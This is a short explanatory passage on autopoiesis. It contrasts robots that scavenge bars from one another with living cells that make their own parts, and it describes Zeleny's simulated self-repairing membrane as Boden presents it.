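The difference between taking parts from others and making new ones matters most over the long run. Suppose ten robots have ten bars each, and one bar breaks every day. A robot can stay whole by taking bars from the others, but unless people make more, the group will have 70 bars left after a month and none after 100 days. Organisms also eat each other, but plants and other organisms keep making new living matter from simple materials such as carbon dioxide and water.

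A living cell makes the parts that hold it together, which a robot that only finds its own energy does not do. Milan Zeleny's computer model from the 1970s, which Boden describes, simulates this process. A catalyst turns simple units into links, which join to form a closed membrane. The membrane lets in more simple units but keeps the catalyst from escaping. When a link breaks down, new links can close the gap.

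Maturana, Varela and Zeleny did not consider this simulation alive, because it produced no physical membrane. The Columbia robots have physical bars but cannot make them. To overcome both limitations, a robot would have to use the energy it collects to make its own bars and whatever machinery it uses to make them.
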